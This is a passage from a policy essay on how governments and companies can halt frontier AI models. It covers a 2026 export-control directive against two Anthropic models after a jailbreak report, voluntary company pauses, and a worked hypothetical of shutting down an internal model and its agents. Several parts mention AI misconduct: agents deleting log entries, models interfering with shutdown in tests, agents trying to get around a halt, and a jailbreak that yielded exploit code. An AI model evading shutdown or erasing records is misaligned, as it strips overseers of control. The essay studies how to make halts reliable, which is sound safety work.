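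These doubts are especially strong for internal use. An engineer who sends Tern a request receives text but not the weights, which looks like the remote use that the older opinions left unrestricted. An engineer who can copy the weight files is a more familiar case for export control, and a January 2025 rule explicitly covered weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Export law is therefore better suited to controlling who may hold a model than to stopping people from using it.

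### The case for the directive and the case against

Officials said that Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and distributed the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first response to the Amazon report was that "this is not a real issue". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Trust was already low because officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the company had promptly cut off a foreign telecommunications firm when the government asked.

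Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports a more substantial argument from another official, who said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems against them, which might take a few weeks. This argument does not depend on the Amazon jailbreak being especially dangerous. If Fable 5's safeguards were going to fail eventually, even a short delay would give defenders time to fix weaknesses that attackers would look for.

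Anthropic replied that it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government and others and had received explicit approval to release Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times, in a report The Irish Times ran as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model days before its release. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to other models, and every one it tried could do it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked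 questions any defender would ask.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show that the next jailbreak would be equally harmless, and it does not address who had obtained Mythos. But officials weakened the government's case by giving several reasons that called for different remedies. A better safeguard might fix a jailbreak but would do nothing about a customer with ties to a foreign military, and addressing either problem would not make federal systems ready any sooner. Barring foreigners is also a poor remedy for the jailbreak, because an American criminal could use it just as well. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, since it cut off allies who were supposed to be using the models for their own defence.

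Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment. It wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent and fair process, and it objected that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern.

### Eighteen days to a full return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and the next steps unclear. On Thursday four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five weeks later one of the four, Jay Obernolte, proposed the FRONTIER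 Act, which would require every order to include rescission criteria.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote in a second letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that this covered more than 100 American institutions and the foreign employees of both those institutions and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. It adds that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide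 on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments. Those Anthropic has published include earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

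Little of this concerned internal use. The new classifier screens requests to Fable 5 but does not change the underlying weights, so it does not restrain Mythos 5 or any less guarded version that staff may have. Anthropic promised government testers access before a broad release, but its engineers could have been relying on a model for months before that release.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. A general release followed in July. OpenAI complied under protest, Perez writes, and the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. The arrangement did not require OpenAI to stop using the model internally.

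### What is known about Anthropic's own staff

The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and many foreign-born workers there needed the models for their jobs, according to Axios. Nearly a week later, many employees still had little idea why the government had acted, according to a New York Times account cited by NDTV. It was also unclear whether the directive covered permanent residents (green card holders). Anthropic's statement referred to any "foreign national", but the letter used "foreign person", a term that normally excludes permanent residents in export law. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* also says that green card holders were exempt, but Anthropic would not confirm details about individual staff.

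It is not public whether Anthropic's American employees kept using the two models. The company first said it had to disable them "for all our customers" and then that it was removing access "for all users", which may or may not include staff. The directive left Americans free to use the models, and an employer can establish its workers' nationality far more easily than that of hundreds of millions of customers. The company therefore had much less reason to shut out all its staff, and its American employees may well have continued using the models.

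It is also not public what happened to agents that were already working for foreign employees when the letter arrived. Suppose a Canadian engineer had started a Fable 5 agent on a long debugging task at 4 p.m. After 5:21, the engineer could no longer use the model without a licence, but the agent has no nationality. A cautious company would stop the agent, while a less cautious one might give the task to an American colleague, and someone would then have to decide whether the Canadian could read the result.

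The second letter offers some indirect evidence that the Mythos 5 requirement had been restricting Anthropic's foreign employees, since Lutnick would otherwise have had no reason to exempt them from it on 26 June. The exemption left out Fable 5. Read literally, the rules would have let foreign staff use Mythos 5, the less guarded configuration of the model, for four days while they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the more guarded one. Anthropic has not said how it handled this.

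Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so staff who lost both new ones could still use those. Among outside testers, the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to an earlier Mythos preview, though the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. If a regulator fears a capability that several versions of a model share, halting only the newest ones removes at most part of the danger.

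### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

Companies can stop their own work without establishing anyone's nationality or finding a statute. They also choose where the pause ends. The table compares the June directive with five measures that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2026.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, June | Customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; unlicensed use by foreign staff | Anthropic's other models; use by American staff remained lawful |
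| Anthropic's rollback, February | Training of Mythos Preview from its latest state; three days of training discarded | Training from an earlier checkpoint |
| Anthropic's freeze, April | Production training environments | Finished models can run without these environments |
| OpenAI's restriction, August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Internal work that met them |
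| Anthropic's training delay, November | Pretraining of the next model, until at least January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research during the wait | Other uses |

The February rollback was more a correction than a halt, and it caused little disruption because the company had a recent checkpoint and noticed the problem in time. In April, Anthropic froze its production training environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. Neither measure by itself would have prevented an engineer from using a model that Anthropic had already trained.

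OpenAI's restriction in August is the most useful precedent for a stop order, because it applied to work the company was already doing with an unreleased model. OpenAI made continued use conditional on security, as the FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to do. This kept some useful work going and gave the suspended teams a reason to meet the new requirements quickly. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged which activities met them. A team with an urgent deadline would have had an incentive to favor a lenient reading, and so would management.

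The November measures differed in that no incident had prompted them. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Staff could keep using the models they had, and smaller-scale research could help prepare for the delayed run, so Anthropic's progress may be delayed by less than six weeks.

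As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. Unlike a delay in pretraining, this directly limits internal use. But Anthropic will have to decide for itself which work counts as capabilities research, and sorting work by purpose would be as hard there as at Larkfield. Two weeks is also a short time to find a fault that appears only in long or unusual tasks.

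In all five cases, the company's own staff were best placed to check the halt because they could see the training jobs, access settings and logs. The public depends on what the companies choose to report. Outside evaluators have studied internal models by invitation, but that does not give them a right to confirm that a pause is in force. In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to the arrangement. Evaluators with continuous access could notice work resuming early, but under a voluntary scheme a company could still end both the pause and the evaluators' access.

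The pauses still have some value as evidence. The companies gave up training time and showed that a developer can suspend part of its work without closing down. But each company chose when to pause and how much to pause. A stop order would come when the company disagreed, perhaps in the middle of a training run it could not easily interrupt.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A government or a company decided to act in each of these cases. That seems unusual, since somebody stopped the system in only about 240 of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept in his study. Where people could have stopped a system but did not, he found that they mostly lacked either the authority or the technical means, depending on the kind of harm.

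The June directive mainly raised the difficult question of whether the Commerce Department had the authority to make Anthropic switch off its customers' access, which Anthropic could do in an evening. The Hugging Face incident was more of a technical problem, because the victim stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.

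The collection probably makes stops look rarer than they are. If an engineer notices a fault and shuts a system down before it hurts anyone, there may be no harm to report, so a collection of harmful incidents leaves out many of the most successful stops. Some incidents without a stop were also not failures to act, because the harm was over before anyone could intervene. Perez's method separates these from incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but didn't, which requires a judgement about something that did not happen. Agreement between the two language models that classified the incidents suggests the classifications are consistent, but both models could make the same mistake if a report left out who had access to the controls or who knew about the danger.

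Legal and technical obstacles may not explain every failure to stop a model either. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could use without permission. He died ten days later. At an AI company, the first person to notice a problem may be a junior engineer, and stopping the model could interrupt the work of hundreds of colleagues.

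## Finding every copy and closing every route to it

Someone with the authority and the will to stop a model still has to know where it is running. Larkfield's order allows two hours to end all inference with Tern, apart from the one copy that checks logs. But a dozen teams have set up Tern for their own purposes, and there may be no complete list of where it runs. The first practical job is therefore to list every server that runs Tern, every file that holds its weights and every route by which a request can reach it. Keeping such a list up to date is much easier than compiling one after the order arrives.

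### Where a model can be running or stored

The engineers' chat and coding tools are easy to find, because hundreds of people use them every day and their requests pass through the main gateway. Batch jobs are less visible. In a batch job, software sends a large set of requests on a schedule, often at night, for example to review the day's changes to the company's code. If Larkfield stops tonight's job but leaves it on the schedule, the software will send the requests again tomorrow.

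A training run for one model can also use another. Tern may be writing Plover's exercises or grading its attempts, on servers that the training software controls and that never contact the gateway. Evaluation clusters, where staff test models for dangerous abilities, are often deliberately kept separate and may hold the helpful-only version. Developers also connect internal models to one another, as Kwon and Casper note, so a tool that appears to use an older model may be passing its hardest questions to Tern.

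Some routes to Tern run through other companies. A cloud provider may host some of the servers, and contractors may grade Tern's answers through a web portal. The inventory should name these firms so that the Secretary knows who should get a copy of the order. The FRONTIER Act would bind them only if they knew of the order.

Stored copies do nothing until someone loads them, so they are easy to forget. They include checkpoints, backups, versions a team has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job), and compressed versions that fit on cheaper hardware. A team may have given its version a name that doesn't mention Tern.

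Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose certain facts about internal models, and several would be useful in an inventory: how each model is related to the company's others, what tasks it does, who has access and whether the company logs its interactions. They also suggest reporting what share of internal inference goes to such models. Larkfield could use a similar figure as a check. If the servers on its list account for only 95 per cent of Tern's computing time, the list is incomplete. An inventory for a stop order also needs details that a disclosure would leave out, such as network addresses, credentials and the name of someone who can switch each server off at any hour.

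### Six places to stop an agent

An agent depends on several things at once, so a company that knows where Tern runs still has to decide where to intervene. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a system built around agents.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's generation of output | The model's developer | Instructions it has already issued, which software may still carry out |
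| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | Agent software that may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server running the agent software | That company or its cloud provider | The model, still available to other software; someone can restart the agent elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's developer | Agent software with tool calls already under way |
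| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Chips the company already owns, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

Halting the agent at any of these sites does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a record that the agent has changed. The list is also incomplete, as Perez acknowledges. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not alter. Larkfield's inventory should therefore include places where one agent can leave instructions for another.

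Perez is mainly concerned with products, where several firms may control different sites and no single one can stop the whole system. He compares this to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet registries cooperated to contain it, but nobody could compel them to take part. He wants every party whose help would be needed to stop a system to be bound by a plan before the system is deployed. Coordination is simpler for internal use because Larkfield controls its agents, its gateway and most of its servers, so it would need such plans mainly with its cloud provider and contractors.

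The disadvantage is that few outsiders could enforce a halt if Larkfield refused. None of the instruments in force that Perez surveyed covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. He discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews a licence. A forgotten server would then eventually stop by itself. But unless the licence could distinguish between models, letting it lapse would also stop Larkfield's older models, and whoever controlled renewals could shut the company down by withholding them.

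### Which route to close first

Before closing anything, Larkfield should confirm that the order is genuine. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could similarly use a forged stop order to get a company's security monitoring switched off just before an attack. Staff should call the government official on a number they already have, and the agents should not help decide whether the order is valid.

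Neither California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies the order in which a company should take the steps of a shutdown. A reasonable sequence for Tern has four steps:

1. Stop new sessions at the gateway and remove scheduled jobs.
2. Revoke the credentials that let people and software call Tern and that let its agents use tools.
3. Stop the model servers, including those that the gateway does not control.
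4. Seal the weights, by withdrawing permission to read the files and changing the encryption keys.

This sequence starts with the steps that are quickest and easiest to reverse. Closing the gateway to new sessions takes seconds and keeps the number of running agents from growing. Revoking credentials then limits what the existing agents can do while staff can still watch them. Switching off the servers third gives agents some time to reach a safe state, which the next section discusses, and lets staff identify the log-checking servers before switching off the others.

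The main argument against the sequence is that it takes time. Some servers accept an access token until it expires, even after someone has cancelled the account behind it. If Larkfield's tokens last an hour, the second step could use up half the time the order allows. A capable agent might also notice that its requests are failing and try to get around the shutdown. And until the final step, anyone with access to the weight files could copy them.

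Larkfield can deal with this last problem by blocking access to the files at the start. The running servers already have Tern's weights in memory, so they don't need to read the files again. A server that crashed couldn't reload them, but Larkfield could make an exception for the log-checking copy. Changing the encryption keys and checking that every stored copy is locked can wait until the end.

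The order of steps should also depend on the danger. Some Tern agents hold a power company's passwords, so Larkfield should cut their outside network connections before doing anything else. If the main fear were that an employee would steal the model, Larkfield should deal with the weight files first. Cutting the electricity is a last resort because it could destroy the records needed to understand what happened.

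### Models made from the halted one

Sealing Tern's weights has limited value if an almost identical model is running under another name. Two clauses in the July text of the FRONTIER Act address this, and both apply unless the order provides otherwise.

The clause on modified models covers any model made by changing the weights of the model named in the order, no matter when Larkfield made the change. Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing some weights) and merging with another model. The clause on derived models covers any model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, but only if Larkfield develops it after receiving the order.

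Larkfield made Tern by modifying earlier checkpoints, so those checkpoints are not derivatives of Tern, and an order should list them explicitly, as Larkfield's does. Whether an old checkpoint is dangerous depends on when the problem arose in training. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent work to "an earlier version", which is sensible only if that version doesn't have the same problem.

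A more serious gap concerns small models. Suppose that in the spring Larkfield trained Wren, a cheap model that imitates Tern's answers, using 3 × 10^24 computing operations. Wren has its own weights, so it is not a modified version of Tern. Larkfield developed it before the order, so the clause on derived models does not apply. The Secretary can add models to an order by name, but the FRONTIER Act refers to naming a "frontier model", and Wren is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Read literally, the order would not cover Wren, but it would cover an identical model trained a day after Larkfield received the order.

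The phrase "in substantial part" also has no obvious measure. Suppose Larkfield starts a new model after the order, using material that Tern has already produced. Tern wrote only 2 per cent of the new model's training text (400 billion of 20 trillion tokens), but 70 per cent of the exercises for reinforcement learning, which strongly influences how a model behaves as an agent. Larkfield could cite the 2 per cent and the Secretary the 70 per cent. If Tern had only graded another model's attempts, they could dispute whether training on its scores counts as training on its outputs.

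A narrow reading would let a company keep most of a halted model's abilities by training another model to imitate it. A broad reading could stop nearly everything the company builds, since Tern has written much of the code and many of the documents that later models will learn from. Which related models the halt covers should depend partly on the danger. A model that learned from Tern only how to sort support tickets probably can't break into a power grid, but one that learned from records of Tern's agents at work might have learned to delete log entries as they did. Larkfield could test the related models for the dangerous behaviour, and the Secretary could use the power to "provide otherwise" to exempt those that pass.

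Senate Bill 1047's "full shutdown" instead covered the model, its training and all derivatives that the developer controlled, according to Perez. A test of control is easier to apply to a company than to an outsider who already has a copy. The FRONTIER Act's test of descent could still apply after a model passes to a new owner, but only if someone has recorded which model's outputs went into which training run. The Act's revised text may treat derived models differently.

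### Keeping the weights and the logs

The Larkfield order can end only after the evaluator has repeated the agents' task in a sealed environment, using Tern's weights. Deleting every copy of Tern would prevent anyone from using it, but would also make that test impossible. A newly trained replacement might behave differently, so a clean result from it would prove little about Tern.

The logs are just as important, because they may show which agents accessed the power company's system, who started them and whether they left anything behind, and they help establish which other models learned from Tern. Many companies automatically delete logs after a few weeks to save space, so Larkfield has to turn this off as soon as the order arrives. It should also copy the agent software's records to storage that Tern's agents cannot reach, because some of those agents have already deleted log entries.

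Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act lacks the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights and telemetry, so a Secretary using section 8 would need to write that duty into the order and might have to defend it as part of the restriction. Perez found only a partial equivalent in force. Chinese rules for chatbots that imitate people require a provider to store the relevant records if it limits or stops the service because of a major security threat.

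Preserving the weights and logs carries its own risks. A thief could steal the weights, or Larkfield could quietly load them again. The logs may contain the stolen passwords or working attack code. Larkfield could encrypt everything and divide the key between itself and the regulator, so that neither could open the files alone. It could also record a hash of each weight file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Because there are dozens of copies to protect, Larkfield could reasonably delete the redundant ones, but only after investigators have checked the hashes and agreed in writing.

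### Halting some uses or all of them

A selective halt preserves useful work, but it relies on identity and access systems that a company cannot build in an afternoon. Larkfield has to record whatever distinguishes the people the order bars, which Anthropic could not do with nationality in June. It also has to give each person a separate account, check that account on every route to the model, and make each agent carry the identity of the person who started it.

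Agents are often the weak point, because scheduled software usually runs under a service account that belongs to no individual. Suppose 150 service accounts can call Tern and several teams share 40 of them. If the order bars only the team building Plover, Larkfield can't tell which requests from those 40 accounts come from that team. It must either block all 40, which stops other teams' work, or leave the Plover team a way to reach Tern.

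The rule is safer during an emergency if Larkfield lists the permitted accounts rather than the barred ones, because any account it overlooks then loses access instead of keeping it. This will annoy some people who should have had access.

Instead of relying on its own labels to restrict use by purpose, Larkfield could set permissions that prevent Tern's agents from changing Plover's code or starting jobs on its training cluster. This is easier to enforce than a ban on helping Plover, though an engineer could still copy Tern's advice from a chat window by hand. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a "use pattern", which suggests another option. Software could block requests that resemble AI research, but it would miss some and wrongly block others.

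A selective halt suits a danger that comes from particular users, such as a contractor suspected of stealing attack code. It is much less suitable when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because an agent working for a permitted engineer could behave the same way. It also leaves the servers running, so one wrong setting can restore access. After a total halt, any request Tern answers is a violation unless it falls under a stated exception. Larkfield could begin with a total halt and readmit people as it confirms their accounts, but that would be hard to justify if the evidence supported only a narrow order.

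### One server out of a thousand

Suppose Larkfield's staff spend the first half-hour after the order arrives compiling the inventory below. All the figures are invented.

| Where Tern is running | Servers | How requests reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' chat and coding tools | 420 | Main gateway |
| Batch jobs | 60 | Job scheduler |
| Reinforcement learning on Tern | 240 | Training software |
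| Exercises and grading for Plover | 130 | Training software |
| Evaluation cluster, including the helpful-only version | 30 | Separate credentials |
| Cloud provider | 100 | Second gateway |
| Contractors' portal | 15 | Web login |
| Log-checking copy | 4 | Security team only |
| **Total** | **999** | |

The staff also find 64 checkpoints, two sets of backups and 11 fine-tuned versions, and lock them all. Within two hours they have stopped 995 servers and left the four log-checking servers on, as the order allows.

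They have missed one copy. In March a researcher loaded a compressed version of Tern onto a spare server for a demonstration and called it "demo-7". It has its own password and doesn't use either gateway. Later, when the main gateway was overloaded, an engineer added demo-7's address and password to a shared settings file as a fallback. When the gateway closes, the engineers' agent software sends its requests to demo-7 instead. If demo-7 can produce 2,000 tokens a second and a busy agent needs 50, demo-7 can keep 40 agents working at full speed.

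Larkfield has switched off more than 99.8 per cent of the servers that the order required it to stop. The rest still matter because the order concerns agents with a power company's passwords, and one such agent may be enough to cause a blackout. They would hardly matter if the danger were the total amount of AI research that Tern could do. Larkfield can revoke its own credentials, but only the power company can change those passwords. Even with the central store locked, someone could copy the 500 gigabytes of compressed weights to another machine in 40 seconds over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second.

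Larkfield's best chance of finding demo-7 is to compare records kept by different teams. The storage system may have logged every machine that read Tern's weight files, in which case demo-7 would be in that log but missing from the inventory. If the researcher had instead copied the weights from a colleague's server, demo-7 would not be in the storage logs. Larkfield would then have to look for processors that are busy without an approved job, which would reveal demo-7 only while someone was using it.

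## Stopping agents in the middle of a task

Switching off 995 servers stops Tern from producing output, but it does not finish or undo the work Tern's agents had started. Suppose one agent was changing how Larkfield's billing software stores addresses. By the time its server is switched off, the agent has rewritten 30 of 50 files, opened a database transaction, rented 64 cloud processors for a test, emailed a supplier and started four sub-agents to handle parts of the job. An engineer now has to work out from the records how far the agent had got, because the engineer can no longer ask Tern.

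| What the agent had under way | What happens if nobody deals with it |
|---|---|
| Code with 30 of 50 files changed | The software fails, or it runs and stores some addresses wrongly |
| Open database transaction | The database usually cancels it when the connection drops; until then, other programs may have to wait |
| Test on 64 rented processors | The test runs on and Larkfield keeps paying |
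| Email to a supplier | The supplier acts on it |
| Four sub-agents | Those that use Tern stall; any that use another model carry on |

When someone stops an agent, its sub-agents are easy to overlook. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. It recommends that each agent pass a stop signal to the agents it started. This works only if the company has a record of which agent started which. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process, including work an agent has handed to others.

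Stopping can also cause harm. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process was containing. Under US workplace-safety law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must still let the company shut it down in a safe and orderly way.

### Tasks that continue after someone cancels them

A message saying that a task has stopped is weak evidence that the task has actually stopped. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes pressing the stop key while an agent was running a 30-second command. The agent software immediately recorded the command as aborted, but the command finished and had its intended effect. This happened in all three trials, which used software Joshi had built.

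Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found the same problem in six widely used frameworks, the software from which developers build agents. In each of them, at least one ordinary way of running a tool let its action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can also pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the wait. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, the pause took effect only at the end of the current step. All 577 actions due in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did. Because these tests used very small programs, they show that late actions can happen but give little indication of how often they do.

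Work that has left the company is even harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent places a message in another company's queue and reserves something there. The agent's owner then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and confirms that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the other company's software still picks up the message and completes the reservation.

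### Hard stop, drain or saved point

A hard stop cuts off running work immediately, whatever state it is in. A drain refuses new work and lets running tasks finish. Larkfield could also choose a shorter drain, in which each agent runs only to its next saved point, where it has recorded its progress and has no action outstanding. Perez notes that machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

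A hard stop is the right choice when an agent's next action might be the harmful one. Some of Tern's agents hold a power company's passwords, and avoiding a half-edited file doesn't justify the risk of leaving them connected for another ten minutes. A full drain is better when the danger builds up slowly and interruption would do damage. If the government were concerned that Tern was speeding up AI research over several months, one more afternoon would make little difference, and an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records should probably finish. Stopping at a saved point suits dangers that are less immediate than the first kind but build up faster than the second. If Tern had been writing code with subtle security flaws, a few more minutes would add a few more flaws for reviewers to find, but another day could add thousands.

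Both kinds of drain depend on the agent to reach a stopping place. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how far those results generalise. A halt should therefore not need the agent's cooperation. Larkfield can tell its agents to tidy up, and most probably will, but it also needs a mechanism they cannot alter to cut them off if they don't.

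This is feasible because, as Perez points out, the software that carries out a model's tool calls can refuse them, whatever the model writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends putting shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning, along with a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to terminating it. Isolation is useful when the company needs to act quickly without leaving work half done, because an agent that has lost its outside connections can finish editing its 50 files but can't reach the power company.

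### Making a task safe to interrupt

The damage from a hard stop depends largely on what the company built beforehand. The most basic precaution is to save the state of each task as it runs. Joshi recommends recording each action before the agent software carries it out, and recording the result before anyone sees it. If the record contains an action without a result, the software marks the action "outcome unknown, check before repeating" when the task resumes.

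*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of how well agents do AI research, saves the transcript after every turn. Before resuming, it deletes any tool call that has no result, to avoid confusing the model. Deleting these calls is reasonable for an experiment in a closed environment, but it would be a mistake for an agent that makes payments, because the deleted call may be the only sign that a payment went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, since the reply can fail after the action has succeeded.

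A resumed agent may need to repeat its last step, so the step should have the same effect whether the agent takes it once or twice. Payment systems usually achieve this with reference numbers. If a bank receives the same number twice, it pays only once. An agent can accidentally defeat this protection by making up a new number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a saved point from before the transfer. The agent made up a new reference number and paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without the restoration, it never paid twice. The experiment used one model and one agent program, but Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated or stale actions in 12 frameworks. A sensible remedy is for the agent software to store the reference number, so the model can't invent another.

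Sometimes the company will want to reverse a task instead of resuming it. Local files are easy to restore, and *Cordon* (2026) reports doing so in about four milliseconds. The usual way to reverse an effect outside the company is a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancelled booking. But a compensating action can itself fail, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some actions, such as sending an email, have no inverse. Reversing one agent's work can also break the work of other agents that built on it. Tern cannot carry out compensating actions while it is off, so Larkfield needs ones that a person or a simple program can carry out.

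It is better to hold actions back until they are safe to complete. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Its software makes these effects permanent only when the whole set is ready, so an interruption partway through would not leave the traveller with only some of the bookings. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services treat agents' requests as tentative and cancel them automatically unless the agent confirms them in time. A hard stop would then lead to some of the agent's unfinished work being cancelled automatically. But most services don't yet work this way, and a time limit short enough to be useful in an emergency could cancel legitimate tasks that run for hours.

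Credentials that expire after a few minutes limit how long a forgotten agent can act. Checking permission before every action stops an agent sooner. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks a stop switch each time an agent requests an action, so a halt takes effect at the next action. Khan built a similar gate outside the agent software. Provided that no action could bypass it, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made.

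Neither method stops a job that another service has already accepted and will run without checking permission again. Zhu and Wang propose that the receiving service refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn permission. In their simulations, late actions still went through when the owner had only cancelled the task or only withdrawn permission at the source, but failed once the receiving service also refused them. They also consider services that several parties share. Larkfield's test-running service might run tests for both Tern's agents and agents that use Osprey, the older model. Shutting it down would stop permitted work, but leaving it running would let it finish Tern's jobs. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, it could continue only the work that has a current permission independent of Tern.

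Finally, every agent needs a named human owner, because only someone who knows the project can tell whether the supplier's email matters when software lists it among the agent's actions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running large numbers of agents, has the software report any agent it cannot reach and call in people if a halt takes longer than its declared limit. The owners may be the bottleneck. If 400 engineers own 10,000 agents, each has 25 to check, which takes more than four hours at ten minutes per agent.

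### Ten thousand agents

Suppose Tern has 10,000 agents at work when the order arrives, and that their remaining task times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. If Larkfield starts no new tasks and lets these finish, the number still running after *t* hours is about 10,000 × e^(−*t*/4). That leaves about 7,800 after one hour, 500 after twelve and 25 after a day. On average, the last agent finishes after 39 hours. Real tasks may include more very long ones than this distribution predicts, in which case the agents would take longer to finish.

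Together, the agents would run for another 40,000 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk per hour and the cost of interruption. Suppose cleaning up after an interrupted agent costs $200 and the feared harm would cost $1 billion. An agent with four hours left is worth stopping if its chance of causing the harm is above 1 in 20 million per hour. For an agent in a sealed environment, the chance might be 1 in a billion per hour, so the expected harm from letting it finish is $4. For an agent with the power company's passwords, the chance might be 1 in 100,000, and the expected harm is $40,000. No single method is right for both agents, so Larkfield should rank its agents by what they can reach.

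| Agents | Number | Method | Further agent-hours | Agent-hours in a full drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach outside networks | 300 | Hard stop | Almost none | 1,200 |
| Can change shared code or start cloud jobs | 1,700 | Next saved point, at most ten minutes away | About 140 | 6,800 |
| Confined to sealed environments | 8,000 | Drain with a two-hour deadline | About 12,600 | 32,000 |

The ranking removes nearly all the exposure from the most dangerous group while letting about 3,150 of the sealed agents finish. The other 4,850 sealed agents stop at the deadline.

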